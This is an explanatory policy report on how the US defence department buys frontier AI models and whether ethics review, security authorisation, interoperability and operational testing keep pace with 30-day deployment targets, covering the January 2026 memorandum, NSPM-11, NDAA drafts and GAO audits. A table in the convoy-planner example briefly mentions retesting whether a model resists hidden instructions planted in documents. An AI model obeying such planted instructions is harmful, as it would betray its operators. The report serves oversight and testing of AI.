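# Military AI procurement and whether ethics review, security assessment and interoperability testing can keep pace with it

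## What defence departments buy and the reviews a model must pass

Military AI procurement is the purchase of artificial intelligence systems by defence departments. For years, these departments typically bought systems that did one job. Maven, for example, which the US Department of Defense (DoD) began in 2017, finds and labels objects in imagery and video. Defence departments now also buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These usually come from commercial developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A single model can summarise intelligence reports, write software and draft plans, and its developer may replace it within months.

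In the United States, military AI is meant to go through three kinds of review before use. Ethics review checks that a use of AI is lawful, accountable and within policy. Security assessment checks that the military can trust a system and its supplier with the data and networks involved. Interoperability testing checks that a system exchanges data and works correctly with other systems, services or allies. These reviews were developed for products that change slowly, but the Pentagon now wants to use new models within 30 days of their public release.

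The US defence department's reviewers have a lot to cover, since the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most of the public rules on these reviews are American. Other countries run comparable checks but publish less about them.

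### What the money buys

A department that buys a frontier model seldom receives a copy that it can open and inspect. It usually pays for a bundle, and several companies may supply the parts:

- access to the model, meaning the right to send it text or images and receive answers;
- a cloud service, whose data centres run the model and hold the data that users send to it;
- software that connects the model to military databases, controls who may see what, and keeps logs;
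- updates, including new versions of the model itself.

A radio or a truck is simpler to buy than an AI system. The buyer tests a sample, accepts the design and freezes it, and the test report stays valid until somebody changes the design. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, list several reasons why buying AI is different. Its answers vary across inputs and conditions, so nobody can test it exhaustively. Its performance can decline when missions or data change, even if the code stays the same. It also depends on upstream models and datasets, which can carry hidden flaws into the finished system. If the model is hosted, the developer can change it without any action by the buyer, unless the contract fixes the version.

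Lugo and Davis also see two buying patterns diverging. For office and headquarters work, the Pentagon buys department-wide licences, as with GenAI.mil, its portal for generative AI. For vehicles, satellites and forward positions with poor connections, a programme office has to install the model on the equipment and take responsibility for integrating, checking and upgrading it. A licence can give very many users a new version at once, while a programme office has to plan each upgrade.

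### How the Pentagon buys it

The Software Acquisition Pathway is the Pentagon's main route for software. In the planning phase, a programme writes its acquisition, test, cybersecurity and support strategies. In the execution phase, developers build, test and release software in short cycles. The programme should deliver a first usable version within a year. Lugo and Davis worked through the planning phase for two invented programmes, an AI targeting aid and a conventional flight planner. They found solid guidance on modular design and general cybersecurity, but weak or missing guidance on when to retrain a model and how to handle a decline in its performance. Their study examined written policy, so it cannot show how real programmes manage these problems in practice.

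The middle tier of acquisition suits projects that can produce results within about five years. Programmes use it to build a prototype that works in the field or to manufacture a design that already works. A new command vehicle with a built-in AI model might take this route, but a chatbot subscription would not need it.

Prototype agreements, known in law as "other transactions", are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. They appeal to companies that do not normally sell to the military and want to avoid its accounting and contracting requirements. If the department chose the supplier competitively and the prototype succeeds, the department can move to production without a new competition. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced such an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million.

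Systems bought through any of these routes still need security approval. The DoD (2022) instruction on the Risk Management Framework applies the department's cybersecurity requirements to all systems, however they are bought.

### Ethics review

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. People must exercise judgement and remain responsible for how they use AI (responsible). Developers must limit unintended bias (equitable). Staff must be able to understand and audit how a system was made and how it works (traceable). A system must have defined uses, and testers must check that it is safe and effective in those uses (reliable). Operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off (governable).

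The department calls its method for applying these principles Responsible AI, and in 2022 it set out 64 lines of work to implement it. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads this work. Its charter made it responsible for AI assurance policy, including the application of the 2020 principles. The office also leads the adoption of AI, so it both promotes the technology and oversees its responsible use. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office from under the deputy secretary to under the research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service called this change "an effective demotion" in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

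The central office writes guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. GAO describes this as a federated approach, and it has no equivalent of the single signature that ends a security assessment. As evidence, a programme produces descriptions of the intended use, records of training data and known limits, and test results. The principles apply at every stage of a system's life, but they do not settle whether a new model version needs another review. In practice, that judgement falls largely to the programme. The content of the review has also changed. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy redefined Responsible AI to mean, in part, using models free of developers' usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

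Legal review of new weapons is older and narrower. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a similar review before the department acquires a weapon. A military or civilian government lawyer examines the weapon's design, intended use and available test data to determine whether a specific rule bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. The lawyer then writes an opinion. A significant change to the weapon or its intended use requires a new review. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

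A general-purpose model is not a weapon when the department buys it, but it may become part of one later if somebody connects its output to a targeting system. A review triggered by the purchase of weapons can miss that change.

### Security assessment

Security assessment ends with an authority to operate, a senior official's signed acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a given network. The programme first decides how sensitive its data is. It then selects and implements security controls, such as encryption or access logs, and an assessor checks them. The official receives a security plan, the assessor's report and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses, and adds a decision document. Under DoD's framework instruction, this official must be a government employee and cannot delegate the decision. The official can grant full approval, approve with conditions, give interim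 permission to test, or refuse.

After approval, the system's owner must record changes to the system and its surroundings, assessors retest the controls, and the official can downgrade or revoke the authority at any time. A new model version is a change, but whether it requires a new decision depends on how the official judges the risk.

More sensitive data requires stricter controls. The Pentagon uses numbered impact levels for cloud services: level 2 for public and other low-risk information, level 4 for controlled unclassified information, level 5 for more sensitive unclassified data and unclassified national security systems, and level 6 for data classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's shared computing, issues provisional authorisations for cloud services at these levels.

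Such an authorisation covers only one mission, though suppliers often take it for blanket permission. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that the official assesses people, procedures and technology together for that mission, so the same software needs a separate authorisation when a different unit uses it for a different purpose. Using raw intelligence usually requires a second approval, from an official whose power comes from the intelligence community. The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is also open to interpretation, because it depends on whether a system counts as a national security system, and commanders tend to think that theirs does.

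The workload varies widely. The federal catalogue lists over 1,000 possible controls, and several hundred apply to a typical military system. A programme that builds on a platform the government has already approved can inherit more than 80 per cent of them. Carroll also cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which approval took up to 36 months, but one firm's projects are weak evidence of the average time.

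The process is changing. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that a new five-phase model with more automation and monitoring replaces the Risk Management Framework. Yet the DoD CIO's online library still listed the framework instruction in July 2026. The September 2026 software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026), also requires continuous authorisation, in which an official relies on a steady flow of automated evidence from an approved development process instead of starting again with each release. (DoW stands for Department of War, the department's second name since September 2025.) Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reported that the Army opened its own faster accreditation service for software vendors in October 2026 and planned to use frontier models in the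 security testing.

### Interoperability testing

A system that must share data across the services needs an interoperability certification. The Joint Staff sets the exchange requirements, and the Joint Interoperability Test Command, part of the Defense Information Systems Agency, does the testing. Its testers want to see the interface specifications and the results of real exchanges with the other systems, on a network like the one users will have. A system that passes receives the certification, and one with unfinished work may receive temporary permission to operate. The certification lapses after a fixed term, or sooner if a change affects the data exchange.

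The Pentagon tries to make such changes cheaper through modular open architecture, a design with published interfaces that lets engineers replace one component without rebuilding the rest. The September 2026 instruction tells the services and agencies to design software this way. The approach suits model replacement well, but a published interface specifies only the format of a message, and the component that writes the message determines its meaning. A new model can return correctly formatted coordinates that use the wrong map grid, and the receiving system will accept them.

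### Developmental and operational testing

Testing supplies evidence to all three reviews. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes two main types. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for faults in the design while there is still time to fix them. In operational testing, the government checks whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. A realistic cybersecurity test may include representative users, network defenders, help desks and connected systems (DoD, 2023).

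A model that answers 95 per cent of engineers' prepared questions correctly may still do badly when tired staff use it with incomplete reports. They will ask different questions, and they may not notice the wrong answers.

The people who run a programme answer for its cost and schedule, and a bad operational test threatens both. GAO found that weapon programmes regularly begin with optimistic assumptions about how their systems will perform in tests. Congress therefore created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) in 1983, outside the chain of command that buys equipment. The services still run the tests, but the office sets policy, monitors the work, and by law must approve the operational test plans of major programmes. A department-wide software licence may not count as a major programme, which would weaken the independent check.

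The department's December 2024 manual on the operational testing of AI sets detailed rules, but it excludes generative AI, including the language models that the Pentagon is now buying, until suitable test procedures mature (DoD, 2024). For the systems it covers, the manual requires testing to "keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and to continue after fielding. Programme managers must set the criteria that trigger another test. Testers must hold back a dataset that the developer never sees, and they need access to training data and technical details of the model. Even without the exclusion, the demand for training data would be hard to meet, since frontier developers generally keep theirs secret.

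Newer rules cover part of the gap. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the September 2026 instruction requires services and agencies to verify before deployment that an AI capability's performance benchmarks are sufficient, and to monitor them in use. It also combines developmental and operational testing into one continuous effort, and operational testers accept automated results as evidence if the results are realistic enough.

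### One assistant, two models

Suppose an army headquarters wants an AI assistant to draft plans for supply convoys. It signs a prototype agreement with a software company, which licenses a frontier model through an approved cloud. The contract bars the developer from training on the army's prompts and requires notice of any new version.

For the ethics review, the headquarters writes down what the assistant is for and names the officer who must approve each plan. Its lawyers conclude that a convoy planner is not a weapon, and ask to see it again if anyone connects it to targeting. The assistant will hold data on unit locations and fuel stocks, so the programme places it at impact level 5. The cloud platform supplies most of the security controls, and the authorising official signs on condition that the logs are checked monthly. Interoperability testers confirm that the assistant reads the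 logistics database correctly and sends usable routes to the map display. Engineers test it on 300 old planning problems. Staff officers then use it for a week in an exercise, with a poor network and some false reports, before it enters service.

Four months later the developer releases a better version and announces a date for withdrawing the old one. The headquarters has to work out how much of what it learned about the old version still applies to the new one.

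| Earlier finding | After the model changes |
|---|---|
| The cloud host is secure | Holds, if the same approved service runs the new version |
| Access limits and logs work | Holds, if the connecting software is unchanged |
| The model resists hidden instructions in documents and does not leak data | Needs new tests |
| Messages reach the database and map display in the right format | Probably holds; a short test can confirm it |
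| The content of those messages is correct | Needs new tests |
| The assistant solves planning problems accurately | Lapses; engineers must run the 300 problems again |
| Officers catch its mistakes | Doubtful, because the mistakes may be different |
| The use is lawful and a named officer is responsible | Holds while the use stays the same, but the reliability evidence behind it needs replacing |

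Much of the evidence still applies to the new version, and most of it concerns the parts around the model. The findings that no longer apply concern the model's behaviour, and some take much more work to replace than others. The headquarters can rerun 300 stored problems in an afternoon, but it cannot so easily repeat the staff exercise, which is the only evidence on whether officers notice errors. The officers have also had four months to learn where the old version goes wrong, and that experience may now mislead them.

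### Measuring whether review keeps pace

Whether reviews keep pace can be measured in two ways. One is the delay per model, which is the number of days between a developer's release of a version and the completion of the last review required for a given military use. The other is the share of deployed systems whose current version has been through review.

Delivery speed and the share of models reviewed are each misleading alone. Officials could deliver models immediately by waiving every review, but the reviewed share would fall towards zero. Blocking every update would keep that share at 100 per cent while leaving users with an ageing model.

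Suppose a new version arrives every *T* days, users switch to it immediately, and review takes *D* days from release. If *D* is less than *T*, the average share of systems running a reviewed version is 1 − *D*/*T*. With a new version every 90 days and a 30-day review, the share is two thirds. If versions arrive every 45 days and review still takes 30, the share drops to one third. Once review takes as long as the gap between versions, the share is zero, because the next version replaces each one by the time its review ends. A department that waits for the review before switching keeps the share at 100 per cent, but runs the older version for *D* more days each time.

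Calculating either figure requires more data than the Pentagon publishes. Carroll searched public and internal government sources for baseline figures on how long it takes to get an authority to operate and found none for the whole process or its stages. The available estimates use different start and end points. The September 2026 instruction requires services and agencies to measure software delivery from funding through to operational use, which could eventually provide the data to calculate the delay. Calculating the share would also require an inventory that records the version each system is running, with separate dates for its ethics review, security assessment and interoperability testing, because a current authority to operate does not show that anyone has tested the new model's plans.

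## What the written rules demand and what they allow to be waived

The Pentagon's 30-day target comes from an AI strategy memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued on January 9, 2026. Five months later, President Trump signed a second memorandum, which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to test it. Neither memorandum is a statute. Congress has written separate AI requirements into its annual defence acts, and Pentagon officials cannot waive those requirements.

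### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth wrote in the memorandum to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026) that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with vendors so that the newest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release". He also made deployment within that time a primary criterion for buying models in future.

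The order requires the office to make 30-day deployment possible, but not to deploy every model. Hegseth set no date for the schedule to be in place and did not define "deployed". The term might cover a version open to a few hundred people on an unclassified portal, or only one that has reached field units on Secret networks. Using the target as a purchasing criterion puts pressure on suppliers, and a company could score badly because government assessors were slow. The 30 days start at public release, so any review that officials finish before then uses none of that time.

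Hegseth wrote in the memorandum, under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", that the department must eliminate blockers to data sharing, authorities to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean either that obstacles to testing and authorisation should be removed, which would help reviewers finish sooner, or that testing and authorisation are themselves blockers. The word "other" supports the second reading because it puts them among the policies that inhibit fielding. So do the next lines, in which Hegseth tells staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and creates a board that can waive requirements.

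Hegseth asked for one remedy, rapid reciprocity, that would speed up review without dropping it. Under reciprocity, one official accepts the security evidence that another has already approved. This works best for the parts of a system that stay the same from unit to unit, such as the cloud host. It helps less with judging a particular mission, which Carroll described as the reason each use needs its own authorisation.

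The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements and escalate blockers for immediate resolution". The memorandum sets no criteria for granting waivers and no date for their expiry. It does not require the board to publish its decisions or report them to the operational test office or the people who will use the system. The same under secretary oversees the Chief Digital and AI Office, so one official is responsible both for delivering models on time and for the board that can waive checks on them.

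Hegseth accepts this because he sees military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He says the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He did not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If he meant it that way, he decided in advance which risk is greater, a question normally settled case by case through ethics review and operational testing.

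The measurements he ordered also favour speed. The Chief Digital and AI Office must track how fast its seven leading projects deploy AI and report monthly to the deputy secretary. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions, and these figures will largely decide which systems keep their funding. The memorandum does not require a count of how many systems run a reviewed version. A manager who skips a staff exercise will improve the monthly figures, and no figure will get worse unless the model later fails.

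Three other orders affect what the department buys:

- **Modular open architecture.** Programme managers must insist on published interfaces, with enough documentation for another company to connect a new component without the main contractor's help. The same documentation gives interoperability testers the specifications they need.
- **Model objectivity.** The Chief Digital and AI Office had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, which also became a primary procurement criterion. Hegseth's concern was "ideological 'tuning'" that stops a model from giving truthful answers. He did not say how to measure it. Testers can check facts, but they will struggle to agree on a neutral answer to a political question, and neither result would show whether a model can read a fuel report.
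- **The "any lawful use" clause.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

The memorandum supplies only the phrase, so the clause's effect depends on how the Pentagon's lawyers draft it. A developer's usage policy usually forbids some things that the law allows. (Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to give up two such limits.) The clause is clearly meant to remove these outside limits, leaving only the law and the department's own policy. That makes the government's ethics review more important, but the same memorandum makes parts of that review easier to waive.

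### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and its four aims are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, expects these aims to become contract requirements.

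Trump wants the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Agencies had 120 days to update their buying procedures so they can bring in models quickly from several vendors. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and an agency head who grants an exception must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. That is the memorandum's only 30-day limit, although some commentary says it also requires deployment within 30 days.

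Under the written rules, the exceptions that let an official keep a disfavoured supplier have safeguards that the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, which let an official skip a test, lack. An agency head has to report each exception personally and in writing, and none can last more than a year.

The assurance section is the closest thing in either memorandum to a standard for review. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as doing so under varied conditions, including some outside the intended ones. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it. Agencies must also test and validate systems for security, reliability and interoperability.

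The same section requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block the use of a system that troops depend on, degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". For a hosted model, this would stop the developer from swapping in a new version unannounced. It could also stop a developer from withdrawing an old version on a date of its own choosing, as happened to the convoy planners' headquarters. The memorandum does not say which official must approve each material change or what evidence that official should see, so the approval could be anything from a full review to an email.

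Trump did order named officials to supply the missing test methods. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. At the White House, the science and technology assistant and the national cyber director review the methods before any publication. A parallel order calls for a joint risk strategy with baseline security practices. A third calls for a computing roadmap that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

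Outsiders have little means of enforcing any of this, since the memorandum creates no rights that anyone could use against the government in court.

### Deadlines and what is known about them

The two memoranda set more than a dozen dated tasks between them. The dates below count from January 9 and June 5, 2026.

| Task | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *January memorandum* | | |
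| Deliver data catalogues; name AI integration leads; choose three follow-on projects per organisation | February 8 | Not established |
| Submit AI hiring plans | March 10 | Not established |
| Set benchmarks for model objectivity | April 9 | Not established |
| Put "any lawful use" language into AI service contracts | July 8 | Not established |
| Demonstrate the seven leading projects to first users | July 9 | Not established |
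| *Memorandum 11* | | |
| Revise Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | September 3 | No revised text had come to light |
| Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | September 3 | Not established |
| Issue a classified annex | September 3 | Not established; the contents are secret |
| Write a computing roadmap, including an AI test range | September 3 | Not established |
| Update procurement for rapid onboarding from several vendors | October 3 | Not established |
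| Submit standard testing methods | October 3 | No sign of delivery; White House review comes before publication |
| Submit a risk strategy and baseline security practices | October 3 | Not established; White House review comes before publication |
| Start data and model exchanges, security partnerships with companies, a training curriculum and a reserve of outside experts | October 3 | Not established |

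Officials may have met the deadline even where the entry is "not established". The testing methods could have reached the White House on time and still be under review there, and some may stay classified. Either way, until the methods are released, a team that receives a new model must test it without a common procedure. The December 2024 testing manual does not cover language models.

Trump gave the job of writing the governance policy jointly to the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive networks. In the same month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established that committee under a chair from the National Security Council staff, so one of the two bodies that had to write the policy within 90 days was being reorganised.

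### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, whose current version dates from 2023. Its best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive also requires some autonomous weapons to pass a senior review. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. The directive already allowed this waiver before the Barrier Removal Board existed.

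Memorandum 11 ordered the directive to be revised within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wrote that the revision was still pending on July 24 and that there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. This matters for frontier models because the directive covers them only if they are part of a system that meets its definitions. A language model that ranks targets for a human officer may not be covered.

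*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for closing that gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system. Reviewers would then examine the whole chain of programs that combines sensor feeds, picks targets and decides when to strike, with the drone as only one part of it. The change would bring far more software under senior review and so add to the delay that the January memorandum is meant to cut. Revising the policy every year would not solve this either, because a developer may release several models between revisions.

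### What statute fixes

The January memorandum lets the board waive requirements that are not set by statute. It does not list them, so whether a requirement can be waived depends on where it comes from.

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test office approves the test plans of major programmes | Statute | No |
| AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act | Statute | No, but the department fills in much of the detail |
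| Agencies protect their information systems | Statute | No |
| Testing and assurance under Memorandum 11 | Presidential order | Presumably not, since the president outranks the board |
| Pentagon's own steps towards an authority to operate | Department policy | Yes |
| Interoperability certification procedure | Department policy | Yes |
| Five ethical principles and the Responsible AI process | Department policy | Yes |
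| 2024 manual on testing AI | Department policy | Yes |
| Legal review of new weapons | Department policy | On the wording, yes, but the law of war still applies |

Most of the reviews that apply to a frontier model are in the lower half of the table. The strongest statutory check, approval of the test plan by the operational test office, may not apply to a department-wide software licence. The convoy planners could ask the board to excuse them from repeating their staff exercise with the new model, and no statute would clearly prevent the board from agreeing. Officials would still have to protect the data in the system, although the board could shorten the steps for showing that they have done so.

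Legal review is the most surprising entry. Whether a weapon is lawful does not depend on a lawyer's opinion, so waiving the review would leave the legal duty in place but remove the procedure for checking whether the department is meeting it.

Congress has added to the statutory rules through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Lawfare reports that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has come through this act. The fiscal 2026 version became law in December 2025, a few weeks before Hegseth's memorandum. The Institute for Law & AI considers several of its provisions especially important, including a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, "digital sandboxes" where staff can experiment with AI, physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI purchases, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

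The act also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials. According to DefenseScoop's (2025) report on the bill, the committee's task is to write policy for evaluating and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach human-level ability across all tasks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the committee's report to Congress is due at the beginning of 2027. A committee that reports after a year is too slow for models that may be replaced every few months, though it could decide in advance which tests a much stronger model should pass.

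The act is more direct about the intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the Pentagon. Tech Policy Press highlights section 6602, which requires agency heads to track and evaluate the performance of the AI they buy or build, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness, for as long as their agency uses it. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this duty because it is in statute.

### The fiscal 2027 act

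The drafts for fiscal 2027 would put more of the rules into law, in two different directions. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in its May 2026 subcommittee version, would write the speed target into statute. It would require the Chief Digital and AI Office to build a framework for deploying AI on shared department platforms within 30 days of the AI becoming publicly available. The framework would have to include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the system, and checks on the system's suppliers. To save time, officials could reuse earlier security evidence and rely on controls already in place on the platform.

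The House section contains two requirements that the January memorandum lacks. The office would have to keep a registry of each system's version history, performance, security status and compliance. It would also have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update AI, and report to Congress every year from fiscal 2027 to 2030. These are close to the figures needed to calculate the delay per model and the share of systems running a reviewed version. But they would cover only the shared platforms, not a model that a single programme had installed in a vehicle or a command post.

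The House text also requires the framework to comply with all applicable testing requirements in "law, policy, and guidance". This may not be firm protection, because if the board waives a testing policy for a given model, the department could argue that the policy no longer applies to that model. Congress would have to name the tests to prevent the board from waiving them.

Section 1513 would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies, much longer than Trump's 90 days. Besides autonomous weapons, it also covers AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development, the choice of munitions and advice on whether to engage. The revised policies would need procedures for rapidly fielding a system after a material change to its model, software, data or setting, which current policy leaves largely to each programme. Existing operations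 could continue in the meantime.

A third House section would create a system for reporting AI incidents. It would cover actual harm, near misses and cases where a system worked outside its approved limits. For some incidents, the department would need a written correction plan and have to confirm that staff have carried out any measures in it before operational use continues. Staff and contractors who report in good faith would be protected from retaliation, and Congress would receive an unclassified annual report. Incident reporting would find failures that testing missed, but only after deployment.

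The Senate committee concentrated on human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's June draft would put the existing review of autonomous weapons into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but not its use in nuclear targeting. It also encourages adoption, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the provision putting the review into law came from an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly and would in effect override Trump's order to revise the directive. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing the size of the budget.

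The operational test office would have to ensure that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The administration's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two thirds. If both took effect, the office would have a new legal duty and far fewer people to carry it out, so its sign-off would either cause delays or become a formality.

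On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own bill and the version the House passed in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), printed the same day, has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, an alternative testing pathway for designated programmes, and a pilot of automated data security tools for AI systems. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had unresolved differences. The House and Senate provisions described above are therefore committee proposals, and their wording may have changed in the negotiation.

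### The argument over the memoranda

In his memorandum, Hegseth argues from competition that rivals are adopting AI, the technology improves quickly, and the side that learns faster will win. He does not argue that delay causes deaths, though the Pentagon's case is often put that way. Trump comes closer to that argument in Memorandum 11, where he writes that AI can protect American troops and help minimise harm to civilians. If that is true of a given system, keeping it in review delays those benefits, and no test report will show the resulting harm.

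Hegseth adds that frontier models become "smarter and more robust every day", which would make the old version the riskier choice. This is a serious point, because reviewers tend to treat the system already in use as the safe default. But a new version can be better on average and still be worse at reading a particular map format, and the department will not know until somebody tests it. The January memorandum also applies the same 30 days to a tool that drafts personnel letters, where a month's delay matters little, and to one that detects incoming drones, where it may matter very much.

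The main objection, which comes from procurement law, is that Hegseth turned governance from a baseline that every purchase must meet into an exception that officials can negotiate when he listed authorisation, testing and contracting rules among the obstacles. The "any lawful use" clause moves the job of managing risk from the developer to the government. Contracting officers must also judge "model objectivity" without a method for doing so. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the workforce that would have to exercise this discretion. The objection is strongest on staffing, because officials need time and knowledge to decide properly whether to waive a requirement. It rests on the memorandum's text and the state of the workforce, and does not show that the board has waived anything it should have kept.

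Memorandum 11 has drawn similar criticism from outside the procurement world. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations are less critical in their separate assessments of the memorandum, published together as *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together. The government depends on models it did not build and cannot easily replace, so it needs quick access to several suppliers and its own means of checking what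 they provide. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than the White House admits, and he doubts whether people will trust this administration to carry out the memorandum's accountability provisions.

The procurement objection and Nguyen's reading are easier to reconcile than they seem, because they concern different documents. The objection is to the January memorandum, which creates the power to waive, while Nguyen is writing about the June memorandum, which orders the testing. A programme manager has to follow both, and where they conflict, the June memorandum should prevail because it is the president's order. But that order is general and its test methods are not yet public, whereas vendors and managers can already work to the 30-day target. For now, the target is likely to have more influence on what they do.

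Nguyen accepts that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it", and also asks whether the company, the government's own lawyers, the courts or Congress decides what "lawful" means when a developer and the Pentagon disagree. Nguyen argues that Congress should decide, and that it should write the revised weapons rules, the assurance measures and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the defence and intelligence acts and pay for independent evaluation. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive requirements written into those acts.

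## What auditors found inside the review offices

The Chief Digital and AI Office and the operational test office are central to applying the written rules. Between December 2025 and October 2026, GAO published four studies of these offices, the Pentagon's testing policies and its AI purchases. Its auditors read policies, contracts and staffing records, interviewed officials and surveyed people who work on AI projects. These methods can establish how many posts are vacant, whether a committee met and whether a policy includes a given step. The auditors did not test the AI systems themselves, so their findings cannot show whether a particular model is safe for a particular job.

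### The Responsible AI Division

Senators asked for the October 2026 study while preparing the fiscal 2025 defence bill, and GAO worked on it for two years. Much of it concerns the Responsible AI Division, a small team inside the Chief Digital and AI Office. Officials told GAO that the team's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers.

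The Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news report that quotes the study at length. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the office restructured after its move under the research and engineering chief. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, called three people "a very small number of folks" for such a large responsibility.

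The 378 reported AI uses average 126 for each of the three people, but their actual workload is smaller because the services and agencies carry out their own reviews. The shortage probably hurts most when a project team has a question that nobody nearby can answer. Officials told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them use AI responsibly. It is unclear which skills the division lacks because GAO did not identify the seven vacant posts, as Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) pointed out.

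The department also has a forum for sharing such expertise, the Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide project on AI risk management. Both were reasonable uses of a small team's time, but the team evidently could not run the council as well.

Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that, while the council was not meeting, they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the 2022 Responsible AI plan. Bot Mutiny reported that the Air Force struggled to find out what others were doing as it built its own oversight structure. The council now meets again, but it has no charter that sets its members' duties or how often they meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

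The 2022 plan is behind schedule. In April 2026, 35 of its 64 lines of work were complete, one fewer than the department had aimed to finish by the end of fiscal 2024, in September of that year. The targets were 56 per cent by the end of fiscal 2024, 76 per cent by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84 per cent by the end of fiscal 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

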